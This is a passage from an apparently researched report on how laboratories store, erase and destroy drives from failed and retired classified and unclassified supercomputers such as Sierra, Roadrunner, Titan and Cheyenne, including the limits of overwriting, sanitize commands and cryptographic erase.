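| ATS-5 (Los Alamos National Laboratory) | No rule in the maintenance terms | No rule in the maintenance terms | Enough for two weeks, plus 1% spare nodes |
| OLCF-6 (OLCF) | Kept until destroyed or cryptographically erased | Kept, on a literal reading | Enough for one month, plus spare nodes |
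| NERSC-10 (NERSC) | No rule in the maintenance plan | No rule in the maintenance plan | Enough for two weeks, plus 1% spare nodes |

A stock of spares lets technicians repair the machine without waiting for a delivery. The inventory should include used spares and test equipment. Los Alamos National Laboratory does not want the vendor to put a failed part back into the main machine to see whether the fault recurs, but the vendor may try it in a smaller test system if the laboratory agrees. If the part is a drive with classified data, the test system needs the same protection as the main machine.

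### Repairs by people without clearances

Vendors often send their own technicians, who may not have security clearances. The draft CTS-2 terms called for a "P clearance" for repairs at Livermore, which the laboratory explained is its standard badge for people without a security clearance. Los Alamos and Sandia would issue equivalent badges, valid for a day to a year and subject to a security review. The laboratories did not expect technicians to need either of the Department of Energy's two clearances, L or the higher Q. In their answers, the laboratories did not distinguish between clusters for classified and unclassified work. Around a classified machine, a technician without a clearance would presumably need an escort.

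Los Alamos is stricter about ATS-5, which will be in an area that requires a Q clearance. US citizens without clearances, and people with only an L clearance, may help install the machine, but the laboratory expects the vendor to arrange and pay for security escorts. The vendor must also obtain clearances for its permanent on-site support staff.

The maintenance plan affects how often outsiders need to come in. Los Alamos asked bidders to price two plans for ATS-5. Under the first, the vendor provides support around the clock and reaches the site within four hours of a request for hardware service. Meeting that deadline at night would be hard without cleared technicians or an escort on call. Under the second, the vendor works nine hours a day on weekdays and trains laboratory staff to make repairs at other times. The second plan means more work for the laboratory, but visitors would handle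 fewer drives.

An escort needs to watch the drive as well as the visiting technician, who is probably more likely to take it by mistake than to steal it. A technician who returns failed parts from other customers' sites may put the old drive in the replacement's box and take it away out of habit. The laboratory can prevent this by having its own employee take the drive as soon as it comes out of the rack, record its serial number and lock it up. Anything the technician plugs into the machine, such as a laptop or a memory stick, needs similar care because it may also pick up data.

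### How many drives fail

The number of failed drives is easy to estimate. If a machine has *N* drives, a fraction *r* fail each year, and staff replace each one, then over *t* years

failed drives = *N* × *r* × *t*

A file system with 32,000 disks and a failure rate of 1.5% a year would lose 480 disks a year, or about nine a week. After six years, 2,880 of the 34,880 disks used in the machine, including replacements, would no longer be in the racks, or about one in twelve. At the same rate, Sierra's 4,320 compute nodes would have lost about 65 local drives a year, or about 390 in six years.

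The 1.5% failure rate is an assumption, but a reasonable one for hard disks in a large data center. Flash drives may fail less often, and a bad batch of drives can fail much more often.

| Yearly failure rate | Failures per year among 32,000 drives | Failures in six years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 160 | 960 |
| 1.0% | 320 | 1,920 |
| 1.5% | 480 | 2,880 |
| 3.0% | 960 | 5,760 |

Vendors usually quote reliability as a mean time between failures (MTBF), in hours. For CTS-2, LLNL's *Proposal Evaluation and Proposal Preparation Instructions* (2020) told bidders to calculate it with a recognized standard. A year has 8,760 hours, so for reliable parts the yearly failure rate is roughly

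*r* = 8,760 / MTBF

An annual failure rate of 1.5% corresponds to an MTBF of 584,000 hours. If a vendor quoted 2.5 million hours, the implied rate would be 0.35%, or 112 failures a year among 32,000 drives. A laboratory that planned its locked storage for 112 failed drives a year would run out of space early if the real rate were 1.5%.

The same error would leave too few spares on the shelf. A two-week stock needs about four drives at 112 failures a year, but about 18 at 480. Because failures vary by chance, even 18 spares would be too few in nearly half of all two-week periods if drives fail independently, and covering almost all periods would take about 27. For ATS-5, Los Alamos National Laboratory bases the initial stock on the vendor's MTBF estimates and requires the vendor to enlarge it at the vendor's expense if more parts fail than expected.

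Los Alamos may also ask the vendor to replace drives before they fail if parts of that type show a pattern of failures. Replacing 2,000 suspect disks might take only a few weeks, and it would leave the lab with more than two-thirds as many drives to keep as six years of ordinary failures. Most of those drives would still work, so staff might be able to overwrite them before storing them. Overwriting would reduce the risk from a lost drive, but staff would still have to track each one until they destroyed it.

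### What it costs to keep them

A vendor that does not get a failed drive back loses any value it could have recovered from it, and the customer can expect to pay for that in some form. LLNL's instructions to CTS-2 bidders included a separate price table for "Blackhole Maintenance Service". The instructions do not define the term, but the name suggests a service in which the laboratory keeps failed parts. If so, the laboratories treated keeping parts as a separately priced option.

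The charge depends on the price of a drive. Every $100 in that price adds $288,000 to the cost of 2,880 replacements. The vendor would lose less if it could claim credit from the drive's manufacturer without returning the drive, for example by supplying a certificate of destruction. OLCF divides the costs differently, paying for the media's destruction itself but telling bidders to account for the policy in their maintenance plans.

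Keeping failed drives also makes it harder to find out why they failed. A manufacturer can open a returned drive and look for worn heads, contamination or a firmware fault. If the laboratory keeps the drive, the vendor has to work from error logs, which security staff may need to review before they leave a classified network. LLNL nevertheless judged CTS-2 bidders on how quickly they could find the root cause of hardware problems. Cleared vendor staff can test suspect drives on site, but a test system can't do everything a manufacturer's laboratory can. If an unclassified machine uses the same model of drive, failures on that machine may be easier to study. LLNL had that advantage with Sequoia and its smaller unclassified counterpart, Vulcan, provided that it could return Vulcan's drives.

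Stacked tightly, 2,880 standard 3.5-inch drives would take up only about 1.1 cubic meters, though they would weigh around two tonnes. The expense comes from the locked storage approved for classified material and the staff time needed to account for each drive. A full store is also a better target for a thief than any single rack, because the drives are already loose and taking one would not set off an alarm on a machine.

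Destroying the drives in regular batches keeps the number in storage small and fits NSA's preference for bulk destruction. With 480 failures a year, each quarterly batch would contain about 120 drives. That is enough to mix the fragments well, and no drive would wait much more than three months.

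## Shutting down and taking apart the machine

When Livermore retired Sierra, staff had to deal with all 4,320 local drives in its compute nodes at once, along with the racks, pipes and cables around them. In an ordinary year, the nodes might have lost about 65 drives. WIRED's early 2026 account of the retirement is the best public description of how a weapons laboratory takes apart a classified supercomputer. Much less is public about earlier classified machines. Unclassified machines are better documented and useful for comparison because most of the physical work is the same.

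### Why laboratories retire machines that still work

A supercomputer is usually still fast when its owner gives it up. Sequoia ranked 12th in the world in November 2019, and Livermore retired it on 31 January 2020. HPCwire reported that the laboratory needed the floor space for El Capitan, its next large machine. Sandia's ASCI Red, the first computer to perform a trillion operations per second, was still reliable after nine years. A researcher who had kept it running explains in Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's ASCI Red, world's first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned* that newer technology gave more for the money and that the old machine cost too much in space, power and cooling.

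Los Alamos shut down Roadrunner, a weapons computer, on a schedule it had set when it bought the machine. Paul Henning of Los Alamos told HPCwire that the schedule accounted for maintenance, power and vendor contracts. By 2013 IBM's support contract had run out. IBM had also stopped making the Cell processor central to Roadrunner's design, so spare parts would have been hard to find.

The replacement's arrival often sets the retirement date, so staff can plan for it years ahead. Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, expects a classified machine called Mission to replace its Crossroads system in 2027. Collecting statements of volatility for the old machine's parts is much easier while the vendor still supports them than after the contract ends.

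Before disposing of each retired system, Los Alamos examines how years of heat and wear have affected it. Ars Technica reported that researchers would also spend about a month using Roadrunner to test memory compression and data routing. The laboratory planned to save "a few selected items" for their historical interest. A board sent to a materials laboratory or put on display needs the same checks as one sent to scrap, and arguably stricter ones, because it stays intact.

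### How Livermore shut Sierra down

Livermore switched Sierra off in October 2025, according to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*. Its 240 racks covered about 7,000 square feet, and at its peak the machine drew about 11 megawatts. WIRED gives the order of events:

1. Users saved their work.
2. The supply of spare parts stopped.
3. Staff turned off the compute nodes and the switches in their racks.
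4. They turned off the management nodes last.
5. They tested the cooling water and drained it.
6. They took out the batteries.

Saving work copies the data to another system but leaves the originals on the machine. It helps security mainly by setting a deadline, after which staff can treat every file still on the machine as unwanted without asking thousands of users.

Once spare parts run out, a failed node may stay in the rack with its drive still inside, and the management software may no longer list it. Operators of the unclassified Cheyenne supercomputer in Wyoming left about 1% of its nodes unrepaired after they failed in its last six months. The same share of Sierra's compute nodes would be 43, and staff who listed drives using only the nodes online on the last day would miss all 43 drives.

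Staff shut down the management nodes last because they use them to control and monitor everything else. These nodes are also the easiest source for a list of the hardware by rack and serial number, so the laboratory should save that list before turning them off, and check it against the racks by eye. If staff want to run any erase commands that need a working node, they also have to do so before shutting down these nodes.

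The water test presumably checks the water's chemistry. Cooling water usually contains corrosion inhibitors and can pick up metal from the pipes, so a site has to know what is in it before sending it to a drain. Titan, an unclassified machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also used more than 10,000 pounds of refrigerant. The laboratory hired an outside firm to extract it, which took three days and about 50 storage cylinders. A weapons laboratory would need to escort such a crew.

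The risk of fire in the shredder is enough reason to remove batteries. For memory with a backup battery, NSA's one-hour wait also starts only when the battery comes out. If Livermore removed batteries several weeks after the shutdown, the memory they powered could have kept its contents until then.

### Where Sierra's parts go

WIRED describes three ways of disposing of the hardware. Circuit boards, processors and racks go to an off-site shredder that cuts them into coarse pieces. Livermore has flash storage ground to powder, because a small chip can hold a lot of data and a magnetic field does not erase it. Magnetic drives go through a degausser and then a shredder.

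The compute nodes alone would have supplied 8,640 processors and all the GPUs for the coarse route, and the local drives for the flash route. The standard compute node had no magnetic drives, so those must have come from elsewhere, such as service nodes or storage racks.

The boards are the weak point in this scheme because a coarse shredder can leave a flash chip about a centimeter wide intact. A board can safely go through the coarse shredder only if security staff have decided that its chips hold nothing classified, or if someone has removed the chips. Without statements of volatility to support that decision, a laboratory would have to send whole boards to the finer machine, which is slower and wears out sooner on metal parts.

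Sorting also takes a lot of labor. Andree Jacobson rebuilt retired Los Alamos clusters for the New Mexico Consortium, a partnership of the state's research universities. He used five minutes per node as an example when he told Route Fifty how long it takes to install new drives. If removing a drive takes as long, removing Sierra's 4,320 drives would take 360 hours, or nine weeks for one person working full time. Recording each serial number and locking the drive away would add to that.

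### Sequoia's missing disks

Sequoia's 96 racks held 98,304 compute nodes, each with 16 GB of memory. The machine also had 55 petabytes (PB) of disk storage. Livermore planned to dismantle it over the first few months of 2020, but there is little public record of the work. HPCwire's report does not cover what happened to the disks, and the laboratory does not seem to have published its own account.

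By then Sequoia had spent almost seven years on classified work. If its disks held 3 TB each, a common size when it was new, it had at least 18,000. Livermore may have destroyed them within months, kept them in locked storage, or left some in service on a file system shared with other classified machines. Each of these possibilities is consistent with public information.

Earlier notices are no more helpful. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Purple supercomputer fades to black* covers the retirement ceremony for a weapons machine delivered in 2005 but does not mention disposal, and neither does Sandia's notice about ASCI Red. These omissions are weak evidence of what the laboratories did, because a laboratory has good reason not to announce that thousands of loose classified drives are in a storeroom. But without a published account, outsiders can't check whether the process WIRED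 saw at Sierra was already normal in 2020.

### Roadrunner and the 1.1 million terabytes

Los Alamos shut down its Roadrunner supercomputer on 31 March 2013, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *End of the road for Roadrunner* (2013). A Los Alamos spokesman told Ars Technica that most of the computing hardware "will be destroyed by shredding" because the machine had worked on classified calculations for many years. Los Alamos National Laboratory's fact sheet *Roadrunner* gives the machine's size as 278 racks and 250 tons.

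Ars Technica also reported that the machine had 1.1 million terabytes of storage, which cannot be right. Panasas supplied the storage, and its products held up to 200 TB per rack, so that much would have filled 5,500 racks, about twenty times as many as the whole computer. Panasas' *New Roadrunner Supercomputer, the World's Most Powerful Computer, Deploys over 2 Petabytes* puts the total at a little over 2,000 TB, and Network Computing's *Petaflop Supercomputer's Storage Exposed* (2008) puts it at 1,500 TB. Perhaps someone wrote terabytes instead of gigabytes, since 1.1 million gigabytes is 1,100 TB. An estimate of how many disks Los Alamos had to destroy would be at least 500 times too high if it relied on the published figure.

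Even the corrected figure may be a poor guide to the disks retired with Roadrunner. Los Alamos connected the machine to a file system that all its supercomputers shared. When Roadrunner stopped, its programs moved to another machine, Cielo, in the same space, and the shared disks probably stayed in use. In that case, the shredders would have received mainly processors, memory and circuit boards.

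Ars Technica asked the laboratory whether it could destroy the memory and storage without destroying the processors, and suggested that the parts might be too tightly integrated to separate. That explanation is unlikely, given what happened to a smaller machine of the same design.

### Roadrunner's unclassified twin

Cerrillos used the same technology as Roadrunner for unclassified research, and Los Alamos took both machines offline in 2013. The laboratory lent 448 of Cerrillos's blades (thin servers that slide into a shared chassis) to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for at least two years, instead of shredding the whole machine. Carnegie Mellon's *New Computing Cluster at Carnegie Mellon Traces Lineage to Los Alamos' Roadrunner* (2014) describes how the university rebuilt them as a teaching and research cluster named Narwhal, with 1,792 processor cores. The university left out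 the Cell processors, which did not suit its purposes, and bought more than 400 new disks.

So the hardware could leave the laboratory in working order for someone else to use. Roadrunner was different because of the data it had processed.

It is harder to judge whether Los Alamos needed to shred so much. Under NSA's current rule, an hour without power would be enough to sanitize the ordinary memory, but staff would still have to work out what the firmware and management chips on thousands of boards had held. Shredding everything avoids that work and the risk of a mistake. This is reasonable if the boards are worth little, and the sale of Cheyenne suggests that they usually are.

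### Cheyenne's auction

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) used its Cheyenne supercomputer for weather and climate research from January 2017 to the end of 2023, according to NCAR's *HPE SGI ICE XA*. It then sold the machine through a public auction run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which disposes of surplus federal property. Tom's Hardware's *Multi-million dollar Cheyenne supercomputer auction ends with $480,085 bid* reports the winning bid. Cheyenne had cost about $30 million, so the $480,085 sale recovered about 1.6% of the original price.

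For that money, the buyer got 28 compute racks with 8,064 processors and 313 TB of memory. Data Center Dynamics' *US government puts retired Cheyenne supercomputer up for auction* lists the drawbacks: faulty connectors in the cooling system sprayed water, about 1% of the nodes had failed (mostly because of bad memory), and much of the equipment was custom-made. The sale did not include the cabling, and the buyer had to hire professional movers for the 47-ton machine.

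Similar processors were selling for about $50 each on eBay. At that price, Cheyenne's roughly 8,000 processors were worth around $403,000, most of the winning bid, though selling them all at once would probably have brought in less. According to heise online's *Well-used supercomputer auctioned off for 480,000 US dollars*, the machine was unlikely ever to run again. The racks need water cooling, and a buyer could hardly convert them to air cooling.

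NCAR staff were less pessimistic. They told Jean (2024), in *47-Ton Cheyenne Supercomputer Sold To Mystery Buyer For $480,000*, that Stanford University was still using parts of Yellowstone, Cheyenne's predecessor, and guessed that Cheyenne's anonymous buyer was a research university. A wrong guess hardly matters for an unclassified machine, but no weapons laboratory could hand over hardware without knowing who was buying it.

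NCAR could sell Cheyenne in one piece because its main storage was separate. An NCAR employee told Jean that supercomputers "don't have hard drives" as laptops do. That is roughly true of Cheyenne's compute nodes, but it would be dangerous to assume of a machine like Sierra. Cheyenne itself had 40 PB of disk storage, which does not appear among the items for sale. The sale did include 26 management servers. Such servers often start from a local drive, so someone had to open them and check.

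### Titan's trip to the recycler

Oak Ridge could not find another institution to take Titan, although it was still the 12th-fastest computer in the world when the laboratory shut it down on 1 August 2019. Few institutions could have provided the 4 to 6 megawatts of power that Titan used on average and the three cooling systems it needed. Taking only a few cabinets made no sense either, because one new cabinet could probably match the performance of five of Titan's, according to Paul Abston, who managed the data center.

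The laboratory returned the machine to its manufacturer, Cray, which recycles its own retired machines. After the refrigerant was removed, workers disconnected the electrical supply, locked out the water pipes to prevent flooding, and cut the cables under the floor. They removed the heat exchangers from the tops of the cabinets so that the cabinets would fit through the doors. Eight Cray employees then spent 23 days moving 430,000 pounds of equipment to the loading dock. That is 184 person-days for 200 cabinets, or a little less than one per cabinet. At the same rate, Sierra's 240 racks would take about 220 person-days if the drives had already been removed.

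Fifteen trucks carried Titan nearly 1,000 miles to a recycling plant in Dallas run by Regency Technologies. Workers took the cabinets apart by hand and sorted the metal, plastic and electronics. They shredded circuit boards, processors and GPUs to recover gold and platinum. Only the memory was worth selling for reuse, but Cray sent some GPUs to another of its machines as spares.

Most of Titan's electronics were therefore shredded, much like Roadrunner's, but for financial reasons. Cray could also drive complete cabinets across the country and leave the sorting to the recycler, whereas a weapons laboratory has to find and remove a classified machine's storage before anything leaves the site.

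After a machine is administratively declassified, a weapons laboratory can recycle it in much the same way as Oak Ridge does. Sandia National Laboratories' *2023 ASER CA Summary* (2024), an environmental report on its California site, states that all end-of-life electronic equipment went to government programs or certified recyclers in 2023. This total includes office computers as well as large machines, so it shows only that a site with classified work can avoid sending its electronics to landfill.

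### Why unclassified disks end up in the shredder too

Disks get similar treatment whether or not their data is classified. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit supercomputer stored its files on Alpine, a system with 32,494 hard drives in 40 cabinets. When the drives began to fail too often, the laboratory replaced Alpine and started dismantling it in the summer of 2024. It shredded every drive, although none held classified data. Abston explained that the data still belonged to the users and the laboratory was responsible for protecting it.

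Workers removed each drive by hand, put it in a locked bin and took it to a secure location. A technician from an outside company then fed the drives into a mobile shredder, which could take one every ten seconds and tore them into strips a few inches long. The strips went to the laboratory's metal recycling program. Abston said it was impossible to rebuild a working drive from the pieces. That is a lower standard than making the data on each piece unrecoverable, but it was probably enough for data from simulations of supernovae and fusion reactors.

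The laboratory added about 10,000 drives from other systems and finished the job in under two months. In 2019 it had spent nine months on Atlas, an older storage system with about 20,000 drives, using only its own staff and equipment. The contractor's method handled nearly ten times as many drives per month and cost much less.

Shredding 42,500 drives at one every ten seconds takes about 118 hours, or about 12 days at the shredder's rated capacity of 3,500 a day, so most of the two months must have been spent pulling drives and moving them. A classified site would need more time to check each serial number and destroy the drives more finely, so it should base its schedule on the staff available to handle drives rather than the shredder's advertised speed. Oak Ridge also concluded from the project that it should buy its own shredder. A classified site would have even more reason to buy one,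 because an outside operator needs an escort.

Jeff Broughton, then a manager at NERSC, told Route Fifty that the center sent its disks to firms that grind them up, out of "an abundance of caution", though it had no high-security data.

| Machine | Work | Retired | Computing hardware | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | Mostly classified | March 2013 | Mostly shredded | Shared file system, probably kept in use |
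| Cerrillos | Unclassified | 2013 | 448 blades lent to Carnegie Mellon | University bought new disks |
| Titan | Unclassified | August 2019 | Recycled; memory resold | About 20,000 Atlas drives, handled on site over nine months |
| Sequoia | Classified from 2013 | January 2020 | Dismantled; destination not public | 55 PB; fate not public |
| Cheyenne | Unclassified | December 2023 | Auctioned | Not listed in the sale |
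| Alpine (Summit's storage) | Unclassified | 2024 | Summit stayed in service | 32,494 drives shredded |
| Sierra | Classified | October 2025 | Coarsely shredded off site | Flash ground to powder; disks degaussed and shredded |

### Finding a second owner

Federal centers are supposed to look for another user before they scrap a machine. According to Broughton, a center usually first tries to trade in the old computer to the company supplying the new one, which can use the parts as spares. If that fails, the center reuses what it can. It then lists the rest on GSAXcess, a federal website where other agencies get first choice, followed by state and local governments and finally the public. Hopper, a Cray machine that NERSC had recently retired, could not be traded in because its parts didn't fit Cray's newer models. Moving and reinstalling such a machine professionally could cost a new owner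 as much as $400,000.

Smaller equipment is easier to pass on to new owners. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had six old tape libraries, which are cabinets in which robots fetch cartridges from shelves. It gave four to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration through GSAXcess, and a leasing business took the other two. The new owners paid for packing and shipping. Nearly all the data in a tape library is on the cartridges, so a site can keep those and release the rest of the library, as long as it checks the tape drives and controllers for memory.

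Los Alamos found a more systematic way to reuse its unclassified clusters. With $10 million from the National Science Foundation, the New Mexico Consortium set up a center called PRObE, where computer scientists could experiment on a thousand machines at a time. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *National Science Foundation funds Computer Systems Research Center* specifies that the program was for "open/unclassified" computers. By 2013 PRObE had more than 1,500 of them in use. The University of New Mexico later received one of the clusters, which was expected to be the fastest machine on campus, according to UNM Center for Advanced Research Computing's *LANL donation adds to UNM supercomputing power*.

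Donated machines came without storage, even though they had never done classified work. Jacobson, the consortium's chief information officer, said the consortium could "never receive any storage", giving hard drives and flash memories as examples. He can't have meant every flash chip, because the consortium accepted motherboards, which need one to start. The rule apparently applied to drives and left these small chips in place.

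The missing drives made reuse more expensive. PRObE's largest cluster, Kodiak, had 1,024 nodes with two disks each, so the consortium would have had to find and install 2,048 disks. Jacobson estimated that getting a large cluster running again would take two to three months, with a couple of people handling every node and tracking down faults in old hardware.

He nevertheless thought laboratories destroyed too much. He said that retired supercomputers usually go into "a big chipper" and that some people in government consider this a waste of money because the machines are still powerful. *PRObE* (Gibson, Grider and colleagues, 2013) includes a photograph of part of a retired Los Alamos supercomputer, whose caption describes it as "probably, destroyed".

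Resale prices understate what such a machine is worth to researchers. Most academics had only a few dozen nodes to work with. One group had tested a distributed storage system on 16 nodes, and with Kodiak it could test the successor on 384 machines. This value to research is the best argument for checking whether more of a machine could be saved.

The benefit does not last long, though. By June 2015 the consortium was taking down most of Kodiak to make room for a newer cluster. *PRObE Update & Call for Kodiak destructive testing proposals* (Jacobson, 2015) invited researchers to suggest ways of running the last 200 nodes until they broke. A laboratory that spent months clearing thousands of classified boards for donation might gain two or three years of research from them, and the recipient would then have to dispose of the hardware again.

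## Deciding whether erasure is enough

If staff could reliably erase drives, a laboratory could pass on a retired cluster with its disks still inside, and the new owner would not have to buy replacements. But most erase methods rely on the drive's own electronics both to remove the data and to report whether it is gone.

### What the computer cannot reach

When a computer sends data to a numbered address on a drive, the drive's controller assigns the data to a physical location. Ordinary read and write commands work only on these addresses. If a technician reads back a whole drive and finds only zeros, old data may still remain in locations that no longer have an address.

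On a hard disk, these places are mainly the sectors that the controller replaced after errors. Flash has many more of them. A flash chip can erase data only in large blocks, so when a program changes a file, the controller writes the new version somewhere else and leaves the old one until it erases that block. The controller also spreads writes around the chip so that no block wears out early. This wear levelling can leave more stale copies.

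Flash drives also have spare capacity that the computer cannot access. In the July 2025 public draft of NIST's revised guideline, Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of flash, of which 900 GB is available to the user. The drive may put user data anywhere in the 1,024 GB, so at any moment the computer cannot access 124 GB, or 12% of the flash. If the 1.6 TB drives in Sierra's compute nodes had the same proportion of spare flash, each would have had about 220 GB, and all 4,320 together about 950 TB.

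### Overwriting

An overwriting program writes new data to every address on a drive, records any writes that fail, and then reads the drive back to compare its contents with the data written. The Department of Energy's 2008 manual called for two passes of pseudorandom data and a third with a known pattern, which makes the final comparison easy. The software also had to list any bad sectors it could not overwrite.

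The custom of overwriting several times comes from a worry about magnetic recording, and Gutmann's 1996 paper on secure deletion is the best-known source for it. Orvis (2005), in *Clearing, Sanitizing, and Destroying Disks*, a guide from Lawrence Livermore, explained the idea with simple numbers. A 1 written over an old 0 might produce a signal of 0.95, while a 1 written over an old 1 produces 1.05. The drive reads both as 1. Someone with an oscilloscope on the read head could subtract the ideal signal:

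0.95 − 1 = −0.05 (the old bit was 0)

1.05 − 1 = +0.05 (the old bit was 1)

The head also never returns to exactly the same position, so a strip of older data can survive along the edge of a track, where a magnetic force microscope might detect it. Orvis's figures look like an illustration of the principle rather than measurements from a particular drive.

Official advice has since moved away from repeated passes. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that people have used from one to 39 passes, and they recommend against multiple passes because the extra ones add very little protection. They think even a simple overwrite typically hinders recovery by advanced laboratory methods. There does not seem to be a public case of anyone recovering a useful file from a modern hard disk after one complete overwrite. This is reassuring for most owners, but a foreign intelligence service that could recover such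 files would have no reason to publish the fact.

Overwriting is also slow. At 150 MB per second, one pass over a 3 TB disk takes about five and a half hours, so three passes and a full read-back would take most of a day. A site can overwrite many disks at once if it keeps the machine running.

The objection is more basic for solid-state drives. The survey *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025) treats software overwriting as ineffective and instead examines methods that work inside the drive, where the controller tracks the location of every copy. Overwriting a single file is particularly unreliable because the controller will probably write the new data to a different place. Even the makers of KillDisk, a drive-overwriting product, do not claim that overwriting purges flash. They tell customers who need purging that overwriting from the computer "does not satisfy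 that requirement" on NVMe drives, the fast solid-state drives common in servers.

### Commands that tell the drive to erase itself

A drive's own erase commands can reach areas that overwriting misses, but several of them have similar names and quite different effects. Schneider, Lautner and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Lost Data*, describe the commands for eMMC, a type of flash chip with a built-in controller that manufacturers use in phones and USB sticks:

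- After a successful Erase or Trim command, the chosen addresses read as all zeros or all ones. The controller may wait until a convenient time to erase the flash itself.
- Discard is looser still. The addresses may go on returning some or all of the old data.
- Sanitize forces the chip to remove all data from the areas that no longer have an address. Together with Erase or Trim, it replaced an older set of "secure" commands.

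A technician who ran Trim and then read the chip would find it blank, even if the old data was still there.

Server drives use other interfaces, whose command sets make a similar distinction. For a block erase, the computer checks that the drive supports the operation, then sends a single sanitize command for the whole device. The controller applies an erasing voltage to the blocks, including spare ones, which removes the electrons that represent the data. The computer then checks whether the erase has finished and whether any errors occurred. Depending on the model, a sanitize command may also start an internal overwrite or a cryptographic erase.

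Chandramouli and Hibbard count these commands as purging, but note that users have to trust the manufacturer to have implemented them properly. Commands with the same name may do different things on different interfaces, and users may find it "difficult or impossible" to learn what a particular drive does when it receives one. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest asking the manufacturer how long the command takes, which areas it does not erase, and whether anyone has tested it. A buyer is more likely to get answers before signing the purchase contract than when the machine is eight years old.

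In 2011, Wei and colleagues reported that built-in erase commands had failed on some solid-state drives. Manufacturers have had fifteen years to improve, so those results are a poor guide to how often erasure fails on current drives. They did establish, however, that a drive's own report of a successful erase is weak evidence that the data is gone.

Schneider and colleagues studied badly erased storage that had reached the market. They bought cheap USB sticks, mostly from Chinese suppliers in 2018, and examined 614 that had been sold as new. They recovered user data from 75 of them (12%). Two of these held pictures that probably came from a factory test. The rest appeared to contain recycled chips, and the leftover files suggested that the chips had been used in smart televisions, printers and voice recorders. One stick yielded 10,298 images, many of them private photographs.

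The study shows that a flash chip can leave its original device, pass through several hands, and go on sale in a new case with its old contents intact. A laboratory that released a badly erased board or drive could not expect to trace its chips afterwards. The 12% figure does not measure how often any erase command fails, because nobody knows whether the earlier owners had tried to erase these chips, and sticks costing a few dollars are weak evidence about server drives.

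### Cryptographic erase

Cryptographic erase leaves the data where it is and destroys the key needed to read it. On a self-encrypting drive it works as follows:

1. The drive creates a random media encryption key and uses it to encrypt everything it stores.
2. It usually keeps this key in encrypted form, locked by a second key. Engineers call this wrapping.
3. To erase the drive, the controller destroys either the media key or the key that wraps it.
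4. The old data stays on the disk or flash as ciphertext, which nobody can read without the key.

Erasing the drive's encryption key takes a fraction of a second, whatever the drive's size. It also makes stale copies and data in spare flash unreadable, because the drive encrypted them with the same key.

The ciphertext is only as safe as the weaker of the key and the encryption method. If a key has *h* bits that an attacker cannot predict, finding it by trial takes on average

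2^(*h* − 1) guesses

No computer could feasibly guess a properly random 256-bit key. If a faulty generator produced a 256-bit key with only 40 unpredictable bits, an attacker would need about 550 billion guesses on average, which an ordinary computer could make.

The final guideline has a reorganized section on cryptographic erase, which BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, has summarized. Taken together, the draft and the summary give these conditions:

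- The drive must have encrypted all the sensitive data before storing it. If someone switched on encryption after the first sensitive file arrived, or if nobody knows when it was switched on, the method is unsuitable.
- The encryption must offer at least 128 bits of security, with keys from a sound random source. Federal agencies must use encryption modules validated under a federal standard, FIPS 140.
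- Staff must destroy all the related keys, including those that wrap the media key or that the system used to derive it.
- If copies of a key exist outside the drive, in a backup or with a third party, the organization needs to know how they were stored and managed before it relies on the erasure.
- Staff should record the device, its encryption settings, how they handled the keys, and any errors.

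The condition about outside copies of the keys would be hard to meet on a large computer. Its storage system may get keys from a central server that has its own backups, so destroying every copy would mean finding every backup tape that ever included that server. Software disk encryption also makes keys hard to destroy, because it typically stores them on the same drive, in the file system or elsewhere, and wear levelling may have left old copies there.

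The Department of Energy's 2024 order requires classified systems to encrypt stored data, so a machine bought under the order could meet the first condition if staff turn encryption on before classified work begins. For an older machine, a laboratory would have to show that its drives had never held unencrypted data.

Chandramouli and Hibbard also drew up a model statement for manufacturers to publish, using an imaginary drive as the example. The drive keeps its logs after a cryptographic erase. If it finds a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that location, continues, and reports success as long as nothing else goes wrong. A bad cell could therefore preserve a copy of the old key while the technician sees a normal result.

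| Method | What the computer sees afterwards | What may stay on the drive | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | The new pattern at every address | Replaced sectors, stale copies, data in spare flash | Read-back and a list of failed writes |
| Trim or ordinary erase | Usually zeros or ones | Anything the controller has not yet erased | None that reaches the flash |
| Block erase by sanitize command | Usually a blank drive | Blocks the firmware skips or cannot erase; logs | The drive's own status report |
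| Cryptographic erase | Zeros or random-looking data | All the old data in encrypted form; any surviving key copies | The drive's status report and records of every key |

### What recent tests found

Meijer and van Gastel's 2019 study of weaknesses in self-encrypting solid-state drives damaged confidence in the technology. Some manufacturers never fixed the faults that researchers reported in such drives, and told customers to use software encryption instead. *Linux disk encryption and self-encrypting drives* (Brož, Čierniková and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of 38 drives with claimed support for Opal 2, a common standard for drives that encrypt their own contents. The drives came from several manufacturers, and some were new and others second-hand.

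In the test closest to cryptographic erase, researchers created a 100 MB encrypted area on a drive, filled it with ones, had the drive change the encryption key, and read the area again. If the old ciphertext was still there, the drive would decrypt it with the wrong key and return data that should look like random noise.

Five drives returned repeating patterns. The likely cause was a mistake in how they used AES-XTS, a standard way of encrypting disks. In AES-XTS, the drive mixes in a value called a tweak, which depends on the position of the data, so that identical data in two places produces different ciphertext. For data *P* and tweak *t*, the drive returns after the key change

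*R* = D(new key, *t*, E(old key, *t*, *P*))

where E encrypts and D decrypts. If two sectors held the same data and wrongly shared a tweak, *R* is the same for both. Two of the drives seemed to use one tweak for every sector. Another repeated tweaks within small groups of sectors, and two more reused those from the first half of each 4,096-byte block in the second half.

An attacker could therefore see which parts of an erased area had once held identical data, but could not read the data. Brož and colleagues consider the practical risk very limited, which seems right, because knowing that a file had long runs of repeated values reveals little about what was in it. The result is more worrying as evidence of poor quality control, since these products were on general sale with a mistake in their central function.

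The failure rate was five in 38 across all the drives, but about five in 20 among those whose leftover data the researchers could see. Of the rest, three could not set up the test area and about 15 returned only zeros after the key change. Recent models typically return zeros, which may mean that they erase properly. It could also mean that the controller returns zeros for any address that has no current data, whatever is still on the flash. The newest drives are harder to check from outside, and this test cannot show whether they are safer.

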